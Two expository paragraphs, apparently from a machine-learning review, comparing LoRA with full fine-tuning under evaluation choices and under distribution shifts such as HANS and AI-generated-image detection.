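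Training choices can also create or hide a difference between parameter-efficient and full tuning. A 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Alderete and colleagues, examined earlier reports that parameter-efficient methods matched full tuning. Many of those reports had used the same data to choose checkpoints and to measure the final result. When Chen and colleagues used separate data and 10 to 20 runs, LoRA trailed full tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. The learning-rate search on the safety classifiers shows that a poorly chosen learning rate can also make LoRA look worse than it is.

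The type of shift may also matter. When new questions come from another source, as in Awadalla's tests, a model's score depends mostly on its ordinary skill at the task. In HANS, a cue that was useful in training becomes misleading, so a model can do well in general and still fail. A detector trained on images from one generator learns the traces that generator leaves, and does worse on images from new generators, which leave different traces. Freezing the weights is most likely to help with new image generators, provided that pretraining covered the newer images. It is least likely to help on HANS, because the pretrained model already represents the misleading cue and tuning only has to make the model use it.
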